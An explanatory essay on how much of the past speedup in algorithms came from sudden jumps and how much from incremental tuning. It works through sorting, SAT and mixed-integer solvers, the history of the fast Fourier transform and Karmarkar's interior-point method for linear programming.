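# Breakthroughs and Incremental Tuning in the History of Algorithms

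## What counts as a jump in algorithmic progress?

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by a definite sequence of steps. Long multiplication is an algorithm, and so is the method a phone uses to find the quickest route across a city. Most useful problems have several known algorithms, some far faster than others, and people have been looking for faster ones for as long as there have been computers. Now and then someone finds a new method that needs only a small fraction of the steps. The rest of the time, programmers improve an existing method, by a few per cent in one release and perhaps a factor of two in another. How much of the total speedup came from the rare new methods, and how much from the refinements?

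What counts as a jump matters in practice to people who forecast artificial intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of advances into months. It concentrates on software, meaning better data, algorithms, code and research processes, because a developer can use an improved system for more research almost at once, while better chips have to be made in factories first. If algorithms mostly improve in jumps, such an acceleration could be abrupt. The size of past jumps also bears on whether a small group could get ahead of its competitors and stay there, as Grace argued in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013).

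A jump, here, is a single advance that improves performance far more than the previous trend would have in the same time. Incremental tuning is a series of small improvements to an existing method or its implementation. Applying the definition of a jump requires a number for "far more", and that number depends on what one measures.

### Running time and problem size

Sorting is the usual teaching example. Insertion sort takes each item in turn, compares it with the items already in place from right to left, and slots it in, the way many card players arrange a hand. If the list starts in reverse order, every new item has to move past all the items before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n items. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two items at the front. It takes about log₂ n rounds of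 halving to get down to single items, and the merging handles every item once per round, so the total work is about n log₂ n.

Running time here means the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes, which is largely independent of the machine. The problem size, n, is the length of the input. Computer scientists usually quote the worst case, keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping its multiplier. The result is called the asymptotic running time, and the dropped multiplier is the constant factor. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting a list of file names in 0.5(n² + n) steps. Here the asymptotic running time is O(n²), and the constant factor is 0.5.

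The textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, in its chapter *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, compares insertion sort with merge sort under conditions deliberately unfair to merge sort. A computer that executes 10 billion instructions a second runs an expertly written insertion sort, which takes 2n² instructions to sort n numbers. A computer a thousand times slower runs a clumsy merge sort, which takes 50n log₂ n. On ten million numbers, the fast machine needs 20,000 seconds, more than five and a half hours, while the slow machine needs about 1,163 seconds, less than 20 minutes. On 100 million numbers, the fast machine needs more than 23 days and the slow machine under four hours.

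Insertion sort can be faster than merge sort on short lists. If insertion sort takes 8n² steps and merge sort 64n log₂ n, insertion sort is faster up to 43 items, according to the worked solutions to a university exercise, *CPS 130 Homework 1*. Programmers therefore switch to insertion sort once merge sort has cut the list into short pieces, which Princeton's *Mergesort* says reduces running time by 10 to 15 per cent. This is incremental tuning, since it shrinks the constant factor but leaves the asymptotic running time unchanged. For sorts that work by comparing items, only this kind of improvement is left in the worst case, because no such method can guarantee to sort n items with fewer than about n log₂ n comparisons.

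Timings on real machines follow the theory fairly well. Chalmers' *Empirical comparison of sorting algorithms* reports that a basic merge sort was roughly 9 times as fast as insertion sort on 1,000 random numbers, 98 times on 10,000 and 780 times on 100,000.

A faster computer does not close a gap like this. A machine ten times as fast tends to come with ten times the memory, so its owner gives it problems ten times as large. A quadratic-time algorithm then takes ten times as long as before, as Princeton's *4.1 Performance, 4.2 Sorting and Searching* points out.

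### Separating software from hardware

Programs have also become faster because computers have, so measuring progress in algorithms requires separating out the hardware gains. The cleanest way is to run successive versions of a program on the same machine. Researchers have done this with solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are problems of finding the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. According to *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015), software improvements alone made these solvers about 580,000 times faster between 1991 and 2013. Hardware became about 320,000 times faster over nearly the same period, for a combined speedup of roughly 200 billion times.

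For many problems nobody has run such tests. Grace's fallback was to take the overall progress and subtract a rough allowance for hardware.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried something more inventive: they swapped the pairs. Their problem was satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula come out true. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 200 test formulas and a limit of 900 seconds for each. The best results in each combination were these:

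| | Old computer (1999) | New computer (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 formulas solved | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 formulas and new software alone added 33, but the two together added 122, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved only three more formulas on the new computer than on the old one, while one of the 2019 solvers solved 118 more. A good part of the progress therefore depended on having both. Fichte and colleagues note that programmers tailor algorithms to new hardware and that the needs of modern algorithms can guide hardware design. A statement such as "software gave 580,000x and hardware 320,000x" assumes that the factors are independent, which is a convenient approximation.

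### Ideas, performance and use

A jump can be a new idea that appears suddenly, a sudden improvement in the best measured performance, or a sudden change in what people use. These events often happen years apart, and much of the disagreement about whether an advance was "sudden" comes from treating them as one.

Even the date of an idea can be hard to determine. The chapter notes to *Introduction*, the first chapter of an early edition of the same algorithms textbook, trace merging back to a 1938 machine that combined two decks of punched cards in a single pass. John von Neumann apparently wrote a merge sort program in 1945. The card machine is a precursor, an earlier work that contained part of the idea, so whether merge sort dates from 1938 or 1945 depends on how much of the idea must be present.

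Performance can jump long after the idea behind it appears. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart of two commercial mixed-integer solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, from 1990 to 2019. One release was almost ten times as fast as the version before it. Its developers had added cutting planes, extra constraints that remove fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones, along with supporting features. The chart aptly labels that release "Mining Theoretical Backlog", since the developers used mathematics that already existed.

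Conversely, an algorithm can be a clear advance on paper without improving performance on any real computer. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 improved the asymptotic running time of matrix multiplication, but to the best of Sherry and Thompson's knowledge, neither it nor its successors have been implemented, because the constant factors are too large.

Performance can also jump without a big idea. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "lumpiness" for progress that arrives in a few large packages. *Lumpiness*, an entry on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that many small insights might each do almost nothing until the last one supplies a missing part and the system suddenly improves.

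Adoption tends to come after technical improvement. Mixed-integer solvers had achieved their 580,000-fold speedup by 2013, yet in 2015 *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* still had to argue against the belief that the approach was elegant in theory but irrelevant in practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise distinguishes how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast they spread through the economy, and reports a dispute over how closely the two are linked.

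### Two measures of a jump

The measures below apply to performance, because performance figures are available. Speedups multiply, so a program that becomes 2 times faster and then another 5 times faster is 10 times faster. This makes it awkward to divide the total speedup into shares, but logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log gain of a speedup is its logarithm. In base 10, a tenfold speedup has a log gain of 1 and a hundredfold speedup has a log gain of 2. The mixed-integer solvers had a log gain of 5.76 from software and 5.5 from hardware, so software supplied about 51 per cent of the total log gain.

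One way to judge whether a history contains a jump is to ask how much of the log gain its largest step holds:

share = (log gain of the largest step) ÷ (total log gain)

The other is to ask how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain:

years = (log gain of the step) ÷ (yearly log gain before it)

The research group AI Impacts uses a version of the second measure in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It reports every step worth more than ten years of progress and classes those worth more than a hundred separately.

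In an invented example, an algorithm becomes 1.3 times faster every year for ten years, and in the eleventh year a new method makes it 10 times faster. The ten yearly gains multiply to about 13.8, and the new method brings the total to about 138. In base-10 logarithms, each ordinary year contributes 0.114, the ten years together contribute 1.14, and the new method contributes 1. The new method therefore accounts for 1 ÷ 2.14, or about 47 per cent, of the log gain over the eleven years. But it equals only 1 ÷ 0.114, or about 8.8, years of progress at the earlier rate, so it would not count as a jump if the cutoff were ten years.

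The two answers differ because the years measure depends heavily on how fast the field was already moving. Here is the same tenfold step after ten years at three different speeds:

| Yearly gain before the step | Total speedup | Share of log gain in the step | Years of earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05x | 16x | 83% | 47 |
| 1.3x | 138x | 47% | 8.8 |
| 2x | 10,240x | 25% | 3.3 |

In the slow field, a 1.63x improvement would match ten years of progress at the trend rate, while the fast field would need 1,024x. A ten-year cutoff therefore tests how surprising an advance is more than how large it is. An advance that users would barely notice can pass if the field had made almost no progress before it.

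A different weakness of the share is that it shrinks as the record gets longer. If a step equals Y years of a steady trend and the record holds k years of that trend, the share is Y ÷ (Y + k). With Y = 8.8 and k = 10, this gives the 47 per cent above. If the same trend continues for another ten years, the share falls to about 31 per cent, though the step has not changed. The share also depends on where the record starts. A record that begins with a very naive method will usually have a huge first step that dominates all the later ones.

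The tenfold solver release accounts for about 17 per cent of the total 580,000x gain, measured on a log scale. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that these solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 3.6 years. Both figures are approximate, because they come from different test sets and slightly different periods, and the average trend includes the release itself. Still, the release that stands out most on a thirty-year chart represents far less than ten years of progress.

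### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

Problem size probably matters most. In the textbook's sorting example, the old program takes 2n² instructions and merge sort takes 50n log₂ n. On lists of 100 items, merge sort is slower. On 1,000 items it is 4 times faster, and on ten million items about 17,000 times faster. If sorting had been getting 1.3 times faster each year before merge sort arrived, those gains would equal about five years and 37 years of progress. The same invention is therefore a step backwards, an ordinary good result or a clear jump, depending on the length of the list. Sherry and Thompson found a similar pattern in real data. For nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement in algorithms rises from 15x to about 4 million x as the problem size grows from a hundred to a hundred million. *On the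 Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that measured gains in language models depend in much the same way on the amount of computation used for training.

A survey can also mislead by counting only improvements in asymptotic running time. This leaves out all tuning of constant factors, so the history must look like years of no progress interrupted by sudden jumps. The jumps may well be real, but the flat periods are partly a product of the method, because programmers may have doubled the speed several times between jumps.

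Gaps between measurements can make steady progress look like a jump, or hide a real one. Suppose a new method arrives and five yearly releases each make it 1.58 times faster, for a factor of ten in all. Against an earlier trend of 1.3x a year, each release is worth about 1.8 years of progress, and nobody would speak of a jump. But a historian who can find only the first and last versions sees a single tenfold step worth 8.8 years. AI Impacts corrects for this by subtracting the time since the previous data point, which leaves 3.8 years. (In the worked example, the same rule would turn 8.8 years into 7.8.) The correction has an odd consequence, which AI Impacts openly accepts: if a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in one day, the rule finds no discontinuity. Sparse data can also hide the jump in the worked example, because someone who knew only the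 first and last points, 138x over eleven years, would infer smooth growth of 56 per cent a year.

Averaging hides jumps in a similar way. If a new trick speeds up ten problems in a benchmark of 100 by a factor of a thousand and leaves the other ninety unchanged, the average base-10 log gain is 0.3. The benchmark as a whole then improves by a factor of 2, about what a mixed-integer solver used to gain in a year. That average doesn't show how much the trick matters to people who need to solve those ten problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives this as part of the explanation for the steady 13-month doubling, since the benchmark behind it pools 1,892 problems of varying difficulty.

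Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on the metric. Suppose an image classifier improves from 88 to 90 per cent accuracy in one year, and the next advance takes it to 99. That advance adds 9 points of accuracy, or 4.5 years of progress at the earlier rate of 2 points a year. But the error rate fell from 12 to 10 per cent in the first year and then tenfold, to 1 per cent, which is 12.6 years of progress on a log scale. The advance therefore passes the ten-year cutoff only when progress is measured by errors. The error scale is arguably the better guide to usefulness here, because people who rely on a system mostly notice its mistakes, but that is a judgement about the task.

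Measuring progress by the largest case a program can solve tends to make all gains on hard problems look small. At a million steps a second, an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps can handle a problem of size 20 in one second and of size 36 in a day. A day is 86,400 seconds, so a speedup of 86,400x would add only 16 to the size it can handle. For an algorithm that needs n² steps, the same speedup raises the largest case from 1,000 to about 290,000. Grace gives chess as another example. As a program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating, the standard score for playing strength, rises linearly. She argues more generally that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other.

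Pass marks, on the other hand, can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a solver needs 2,000 seconds for a certain kind of formula and becomes 1.3 times faster every year. Its time falls to 1,538 seconds, then 1,183, then 910, then 700. Under a 900-second limit, it fails for the first three years and succeeds in the fourth. If a benchmark consisted entirely of such formulas, the score would go from zero to full marks in a single year, even though the solver improved at a constant rate. This is one reason Fichte and colleagues deliberately picked a test set with a range of difficulty.

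The last source of distortion is the choice of which algorithms to study. Suppose there are 100 algorithm families, each consisting of a stated problem and all the algorithms that solve it. All of them improve by 1.3x a year for ten years, and five also have one tenfold step. Averaged over all 100 families, the tenfold steps account for a little over 2 per cent of the log gain. If those five are the only families people have heard of, the average over the famous families is 47 per cent. Grace therefore trusts competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before they know the results, more than retrospective accounts. Algorithms can also become famous for fast progress, whether or not it came in jumps. In 2010 a council of advisers to the US president wrote that algorithmic gains had vastly exceeded hardware gains in many areas, but Sherry and Thompson object that the evidence came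 from linear solvers alone. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so it treats its tally as a loose upper bound. The fast Fourier transform, Karmarkar's method for linear programming, the number field sieve and clause learning all entered the textbooks as breakthroughs, so whatever share of their progress came from their largest steps is closer to an upper bound for algorithms in general than to an average.

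## Was the fast Fourier transform a sudden advance?

The central idea of the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, had been in print for decades by April 1965, when James Cooley, a mathematician at IBM, and the statistician John Tukey published a five-page paper on computing Fourier transforms faster. On a thousand measurements, their method cut the work by a factor of about a hundred. Two years later, heart surgeons and oceanographers attended a workshop on it. The FFT is probably the standard example of a breakthrough in algorithms.

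### What the transform computes

A digital recording of a sound or an earthquake is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the signal at one moment. The discrete Fourier transform turns this list into another of the same length, which shows how much of each frequency the signal contains. For N samples x(0), x(1), …, x(N−1), output number k is

X(k) = x(0) + x(1)·W^k + x(2)·W^(2k) + … + x(N−1)·W^((N−1)k)

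Here W = e^(2πi/N), a complex number whose powers go round a circle and return to 1 after N steps. The powers in the formula for X(k) trace a wave that completes k cycles over the recording. If the samples oscillate at that frequency, the products reinforce one another in the sum; otherwise they mostly cancel.

Each of the N outputs is a sum of N products, so the direct method takes about N² steps, where a step is one multiplication and one addition. Much of this work is repetition. Because W^N = 1, the N² products involve only N different powers of W, and the same partial sums occur in many outputs.

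### Splitting the sum

The shortcut works when N is a product of two whole numbers, N1 and N2. Write the position of each sample as j = N2·a + b and the number of each output as k = c + N1·d, where a and c run from 0 to N1−1, and b and d from 0 to N2−1. The exponent of W is then

jk = N2·ac + N·ad + bc + N1·bd

The term N·ad drops out, again because W^N = 1, and the rest separates into two stages:

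X(c + N1·d) = Σ_b W^(N1·bd) · W^(bc) · [ Σ_a x(N2·a + b) · W^(N2·ac) ]

The bracket does not contain d, so a program can compute it once and use it for N2 different outputs. There is one bracket for each pair (b, c), which makes N brackets of N1 terms each, or N·N1 steps. Each of the N outputs is then a sum of N2 terms, which takes another N·N2 steps. The total is N(N1 + N2) steps, not counting N multiplications by the factors W^(bc), known as twiddle factors.

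Each bracket is itself a Fourier transform of N1 samples, taken from every N2-th position, and the outer sum is a transform of N2 values, so the same splitting can be applied to both. With more factors, the number of operations becomes N(N1 + N2 + N3 + …), which is 2N log₂ N if N is a power of two.

Repeated halving is the easiest version to picture. Let E be the transform of the even-numbered samples and O the transform of the odd-numbered ones. Then

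X(k) = E(k) + W^k·O(k) and X(k + N/2) = E(k) − W^k·O(k)

so one multiplication serves two outputs. As in merge sort, there are log₂ N rounds, and each round handles every number once.

For 1,024 samples the count works out as follows:

| Split | Steps | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 | 1x |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 × (32 + 32) = 65,536 | 16x |
| Ten factors of 2 | 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 | 51x |

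A single split into 32 × 32 already provides 70 per cent of the log gain at this size.

Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, gives the speedup as N/log N, and puts it at about 100 for N = 1,000 and 12,800 for N = 512,000. These two figures assume different constants. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 ÷ log₂ 1,000 is almost exactly 100, which corresponds to N log₂ N steps. The same formula gives about 27,000 for N = 512,000. A speedup of 12,800 implies 40 steps per sample, or about 2.1 × log₂ N, so Cooley may have used 2N log₂ N there and rounded the logarithm up to 20. With a constant of 2 throughout, the speedups are about 50 and 13,500. This factor of two doesn't change the history, though it is larger than the total saving from mathematicians' later reductions in the FFT's arithmetic.

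### The idea before 1965

Carl Friedrich Gauss had the method behind the fast Fourier transform around 1805. He wanted to interpolate the orbits of asteroids from equally spaced observations. *The FFT* (Rockmore, 1999) describes how he split a calculation of N1·N2 terms into two stages, as Cooley and Tukey later did. Gauss never published the method, but it appeared in his collected works in 1866. The historian Herman Goldstine pointed Cooley to it, but Cooley could not read the Latin.

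In the 1930s the statistician Frank Yates published a fast method of the same type for analysing experiments in which every factor has two settings. The method computes a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses plus and minus signs instead of the powers of W.

The closest precursor came from X-ray crystallography. In 1942 Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos showed how to get a transform of 2N points from two transforms of N points with only about N extra operations, which is the halving step above. They reported that the work took 10 minutes by hand for 8 coefficients, 25 for 16, 60 for 32 and 140 for 64. Doubling the number of coefficients multiplied the time by about 2.4, compared with 4 for the direct method. Rockmore fits these times with 0.37 N log₂ N minutes.

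Cooley judged that Lanczos had the whole algorithm and, with an electronic computer, could have gone to any power of two. In their 1942 paper, however, Danielson and Lanczos wrote of repeating the step, "If desired, this reduction process can be applied twice or three times." They valued the doubling as much for checking accuracy as for saving labour, since comparing the two half-size results showed whether they had taken enough samples and made no mistakes.

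The physicist L. H. Thomas did a large Fourier calculation on punched-card machines in 1948, using a method he had generalised from a library book. I. J. Good published a full account of a very similar method in 1958. Both methods require factors of N with no common divisor, which removes the twiddle factors but restricts the choice of N. Good's method cannot split 1,024, because all its factors are powers of two, but it can split 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. By the count used above, that transform takes 1,001 × 31 steps. This is 32 times fewer than the direct method, compared with 51 times fewer for the FFT on 1,024. Someone free to choose the number of samples could therefore have had most of the gain seven years before Cooley and Tukey's paper.

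Few people used these methods, largely because their problems were small. If 8 coefficients take 10 minutes and the time grows with the square, 64 coefficients take 640 minutes. Danielson and Lanczos's method was about 4.6 times as fast for 64 coefficients, their largest case. That was useful, but people who computed by hand already had shortcuts that used the symmetries of sines and cosines to save a constant factor, and doubling looked like another of these. It would have been far better than the other shortcuts at 1,024 coefficients, but by Rockmore's formula the calculation would still have taken 63 hours by hand.

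The idea also spread slowly. Danielson and Lanczos published in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, which few numerical analysts read. Philip Rudnick, an oceanographer, found their article and programmed the algorithm before he saw Cooley and Tukey's paper. When Cooley asked why he had not published, Rudnick said that he had only wanted a program to analyse his data.

Other researchers had arranged their work to avoid large transforms. Tukey helped invent a popular 1950s technique that estimated the frequencies in a signal without a large transform, and Cooley programmed it for him in 1953.

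### What changed between 1963 and 1965

By 1965 electronic computers had been in use for about twelve years and were kept busy. Analog-to-digital converters, which turn a varying voltage into numbers, had begun to supply far more data than anyone had handled before. Rockmore puts their rate at 300,000 samples a second. Transforming one second of such a signal takes 90 billion steps by the direct method and about 11 million by the FFT. On a machine doing a million steps a second, the direct method would take 25 hours and the FFT 11 seconds.

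Tukey worked out the splitting step during a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers. They discussed, among other things, how to detect Soviet nuclear tests with seismometers outside the country, because the proposed test ban depended on it and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist at the meeting, saw that long seismic records would need this calculation. In late 1963 he took the notes he had made there with Tukey to IBM's computing centre, where the job went to Cooley. To conceal the military purpose, Garwin said he wanted to study the spins in a crystal of helium-3.

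By his own account, Cooley did not see the job's significance and gave it a lower priority than his own research. Garwin kept telephoning him, and sometimes called his manager. Once the program was ready, Garwin promoted it through his contacts, and requests for copies began to arrive.

The algorithm was published almost by accident. A patent attorney who attended IBM's mathematics seminars suggested that it might be patentable. IBM was unsure it could get a patent, because Tukey was not an employee, and preferred to make sure that nobody else could. It also expected to earn its money from computers, and a method for analysing huge records would help sell them. Cooley therefore wrote the paper to put the algorithm in the public domain, and *Mathematics of Computation* printed it eight months after he submitted it.

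Lee Alsop, a geophysicist in Cooley's department, tried the algorithm on 2,048 samples from an earthquake. It gave the promised speedup and was also more accurate, since fewer operations leave less room for rounding errors. IBM then bought full-page advertisements in *Scientific American* to describe Alsop's results. Engineers at MIT who had developed digital methods for speech, music and images had been held back mainly by the amount of computing required, and they adopted the FFT at once.

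Garwin's persistence probably made the FFT widely known sooner, but it would hardly have stayed obscure for long without him. Lloyd Welch at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory derived an FFT independently at about the same time, and Roger Hockney was using a form of it to solve physics equations before he had seen any of the papers. Cooley had heard of several other discoveries of the method. That so many people found it within a few years suggests that computers and data had created a strong demand for it.

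Even with the new algorithm, the largest problems needed further work. The French researcher Janine Connes had a record of about 512,000 measurements of infrared light, too long for the fast memory of any existing machine. Her data were also real numbers with a symmetry, which made three quarters of the standard calculation redundant. Cooley and others devised versions of the algorithm that removed the redundancy, and Norman Brenner of MIT wrote a program that kept most of the data in slower storage. Connes was then able to compute the infrared spectra of the planets.

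### Tuning since 1965

Later researchers have counted exactly how many additions and multiplications of real numbers the FFT needs. When the length N is a power of two, the basic halving method takes about 5N log₂ N operations. In 1968 R. Yavne reduced the constant from 5 to 4 with a method now called split-radix, which transforms the even-numbered samples as one half-size problem and the odd-numbered samples as two quarter-size problems. Its exact count, 4N log₂ N − 6N + 8, remained the record for 35 years. Haynal and Haynal write in *Generating and Searching Families of FFT Algorithms* (2011) that it was widely believed to be the best possible.

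James Van Buskirk broke the record for the lowest operation count in 2004 with software he posted online. Johnson and Frigo (2007), in *A modified split-radix FFT with fewer arithmetic operations*, then found a simple recursive method with the same count, about 6 per cent below Yavne's for large N. The saving comes from rescaling the twiddle factors so that some multiplications take fewer operations. Alman and Rao (2022), in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity*, lowered the leading constant in the operation count to 15/4.

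| Method | Constant in front of N log₂ N | Gain over the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooley and Tukey, 1965 | 5 | – |
| Yavne, 1968 | 4 | 1.25x |
| Van Buskirk, 2004; Johnson and Frigo, 2007 | 3.778 | 1.06x |
| Sergeev, 2017 | 3.769 | 1.002x |
| Alman and Rao, 2022 | 3.75 | 1.005x |

The gains multiply to 1.33x in 57 years, or about half a per cent a year, despite considerable effort. A bibliography of efficient Fourier algorithms had over 3,400 entries by the mid-1990s, according to *Notes on the FFT* (Burrus, 1997). Much of that work, however, concerned other lengths, related transforms and particular machines.

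Arithmetic also stopped taking up most of the running time. Johnson and Frigo (2026) explain in *Implementing FFTs in Practice* that it often did so until fast floating-point hardware became common. After that, the order in which a program reads its memory mattered more. A processor fetches neighbouring numbers together into a small, fast cache, but the splitting step combines numbers that lie far apart. The textbook method also passes through the whole array log₂ N times, so on a long record each number has left the cache before the program needs it again.

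FFTW, a free library that Frigo and Johnson wrote at MIT, deals with this by assembling each transform from small optimised routines and choosing the combination to suit the hardware. According to the online textbook library LibreTexts, FFTW often splits off pieces of 32 points instead of 2, and it tends to finish one small sub-transform before starting the next, so that the data stay in the cache. Burrus rated it the fastest FFT for most lengths on most computers. The gain from this kind of tuning depends on the machine and the length of the record.

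### Below N log N

For decades, only the constant factor in the running time seemed open to improvement. Rockmore wrote in 1999 that no faster algorithm was possible, but the supporting proofs covered only restricted kinds of algorithm. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that the belief was wrong. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists its construction among a large group of results by an unreleased model. The construction takes on the order of N(log N)^(1−ε) steps, and Cook (2026) notes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that ε was 10⁻¹³. At a million samples, that would save about three parts in ten trillion if the constant factors were equal.

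Incremental tuning followed within weeks, much of it from contributors who posted their constructions online. By November, Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, had a computer-checked proof with ε = 0.0030201659, about six billionths above the previous certified value. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of this size would save less than 1 per cent at a million samples, and the construction makes those factors larger.

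On 24 November OpenAI went much further, proving that the smallest possible number of operations grows as N√(log N), give or take arbitrarily small powers of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, works out what this could mean in practice. At a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the most anyone could gain is a factor of four or five, ignoring constants. The proof counts only arithmetic, not moving data or preparing the multipliers, and it comes with no implementation. Like the matrix multiplication methods that nobody has implemented, it is a large advance in theory that has not made any program faster.

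### An old idea and a sudden change in use

The direct method takes about 8N² real arithmetic operations, and the 1965 algorithm takes about 5N log₂ N. The speedup is about 160x at 1,024 samples and 43,000x at 512,000. These figures are higher than in the earlier count, which overcounted the operations in two-point transforms. The step from the direct method to the FFT accounts for 95 per cent of the combined speedup on a log scale at the smaller size and 97 per cent at the larger, with the later 1.33x improvement making up the rest. These shares leave out tuning to the machine. If that had added another factor of ten, the FFT's shares would still be 66 and 80 per cent.

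For people who had been using the direct method, the fast Fourier transform was a sudden advance in 1965. Even if their programs had been getting 1.3 times faster every year, Cooley's hundredfold speedup would equal about 18 years of progress and his 12,800-fold speedup about 36. The advance over the best published method was very small. At around a thousand samples, Good's 1958 method needed only about 1.6 times as many steps as the FFT, a difference of less than two years of progress at the same rate. When the number of samples was a power of two, the FFT was no faster than Danielson and Lanczos's method, because the algorithm was the same.

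The FFT therefore brought a sudden jump in use and in the speed of the programs people ran, but the idea had developed gradually and been discovered several times. A well-read numerical analyst in 1960 could have predicted most of the speedup from published work, but would have had much more trouble predicting that a physicist worried about nuclear tests would get the algorithm programmed three years later.

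## Did Karmarkar's method transform linear programming at once?

Within two years of Cooley and Tukey's paper, people in many fields were using the FFT. In November 1984, a new method for solving linear programs, the planning problems behind airline schedules and refinery output, seemed about to spread just as fast. Its inventor was Narendra Karmarkar, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories. People who had tested early versions there told the *New York Times* that it already appeared many times faster than the standard method (Gleick, 1984). But AT&T published no detailed results until 1989, and by then the standard method was improving quickly too.

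### Linear programs and the simplex method

A linear program asks for the plan with the highest profit, or the lowest cost, when profit and all the limits are linear, so that twice as much of an activity earns twice as much and uses twice as much. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs and y tables a day. A chair takes one hour and one plank and earns $30, while a table takes one hour and two planks and earns $40. The workshop has 7 hours of labour and 12 planks:

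maximise 30x + 40y, subject to x + y ≤ 7, x + 2y ≤ 12, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the plans that meet these limits fill a four-sided area called the feasible region. Its corners are (0, 0), (7, 0), (2, 5) and (0, 6), where the workshop earns $0, $210, $260 and $240. If a linear program with limits like these has a best plan, at least one corner is optimal, so the answer here is two chairs and five tables.

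Real problems have too many corners to list. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. From (0, 0) it would go to (0, 6), because tables earn more than chairs, and then along the wood limit to (2, 5). The only other neighbour, (7, 0), is worse, so the method stops there. Because the region has no dents, a corner that is better than its neighbours is also better than every other corner.

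The first sizeable test of the simplex method, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days by hand, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). In 1953 a machine at the RAND Corporation solved a similar problem in about eight hours, many of them spent feeding in cards.

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed how slow the simplex method could be. They built problems with n variables whose feasible region is a slightly squashed n-dimensional cube. The cube has 2ⁿ corners, and the usual rule for choosing an edge leads the method through all of them. With 50 variables, that would take about 36 years at a million corners a second. Such problems almost never come up in practice, but Klee and Minty's result left open whether any method could guarantee a reasonable running time.

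Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. His ellipsoid method encloses the possible answers in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and tests the centre. If the centre fails, the method discards the half that cannot contain an answer, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. According to the operations research society INFORMS (2026), Dantzig told *Science* that he felt stupid for not having seen it. Programmers soon found the method impractically slow, because its typical running time was not much better than its worst case.

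### Karmarkar's method, step by step

Karmarkar's method moves through the inside of the region instead of along its edges. Suppose the workshop starts with two chairs and two tables, which earn $140. The largest circle around this point that stays within the limits has a radius of 2. The best plan inside the circle is easy to find, because it lies in the direction from the centre in which profit rises fastest. That plan is 3.2 chairs and 3.6 tables, which earn $240.

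The new point lies only 0.14 from the labour limit, so the next circle is tiny and the best step inside it adds just $7.

To avoid this, Karmarkar rescaled the problem before every step so that the current point was central again. Without rescaling, he told Gleick, the direction that looks best is "an illusion". The simplest way to rescale is to measure each quantity (chairs, tables, spare hours, spare planks) as a fraction of its current value. A circle on the new scale is an ellipse on the old one, and here the ellipse stretches along the labour limit, where there is room to move. The best plan inside the ellipse is about 2.06 chairs and 4.81 tables. It earns $254, a gain of $14, and is only $6 short of the optimum after two steps.

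Karmarkar's own version used a more elaborate rescaling called a projective transformation, which distorts the region as a photograph taken at an angle distorts a tiled floor. The transformation moves the current point to the centre of a standard shape, the many-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. The algorithm then takes a step inside the largest sphere that fits in that shape, reverses the distortion to get a better point in the original problem, and repeats the process. Once it is close enough to the optimum, it rounds to an exact answer.

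The speed guarantee comes from comparing two spheres. For a problem with n variables, the smallest sphere around the standard shape has n times the radius of the largest sphere inside it. A linear objective improves in proportion to the distance moved, so the larger sphere offers n times the improvement of the smaller one. The best plan lies somewhere within the larger sphere, so a step to the edge of the smaller one must close at least 1/n of the remaining gap. (The distortion does not keep the objective linear, so the actual proof tracks a related quantity built from logarithms.)

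The gap therefore shrinks by a constant factor after a number of steps proportional to n. If the input is L bits long, an exact answer takes about nL steps. Each step needs about n^2.5 arithmetic operations on numbers up to about L bits long. *A New Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Linear Programming-II* (Karmarkar, 1984) gives the resulting bound as O(n^3.5 L²), compared with O(n^6 L²) for the ellipsoid method. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound is 100,000 times smaller for 100 variables and about 32 million times smaller for 1,000.

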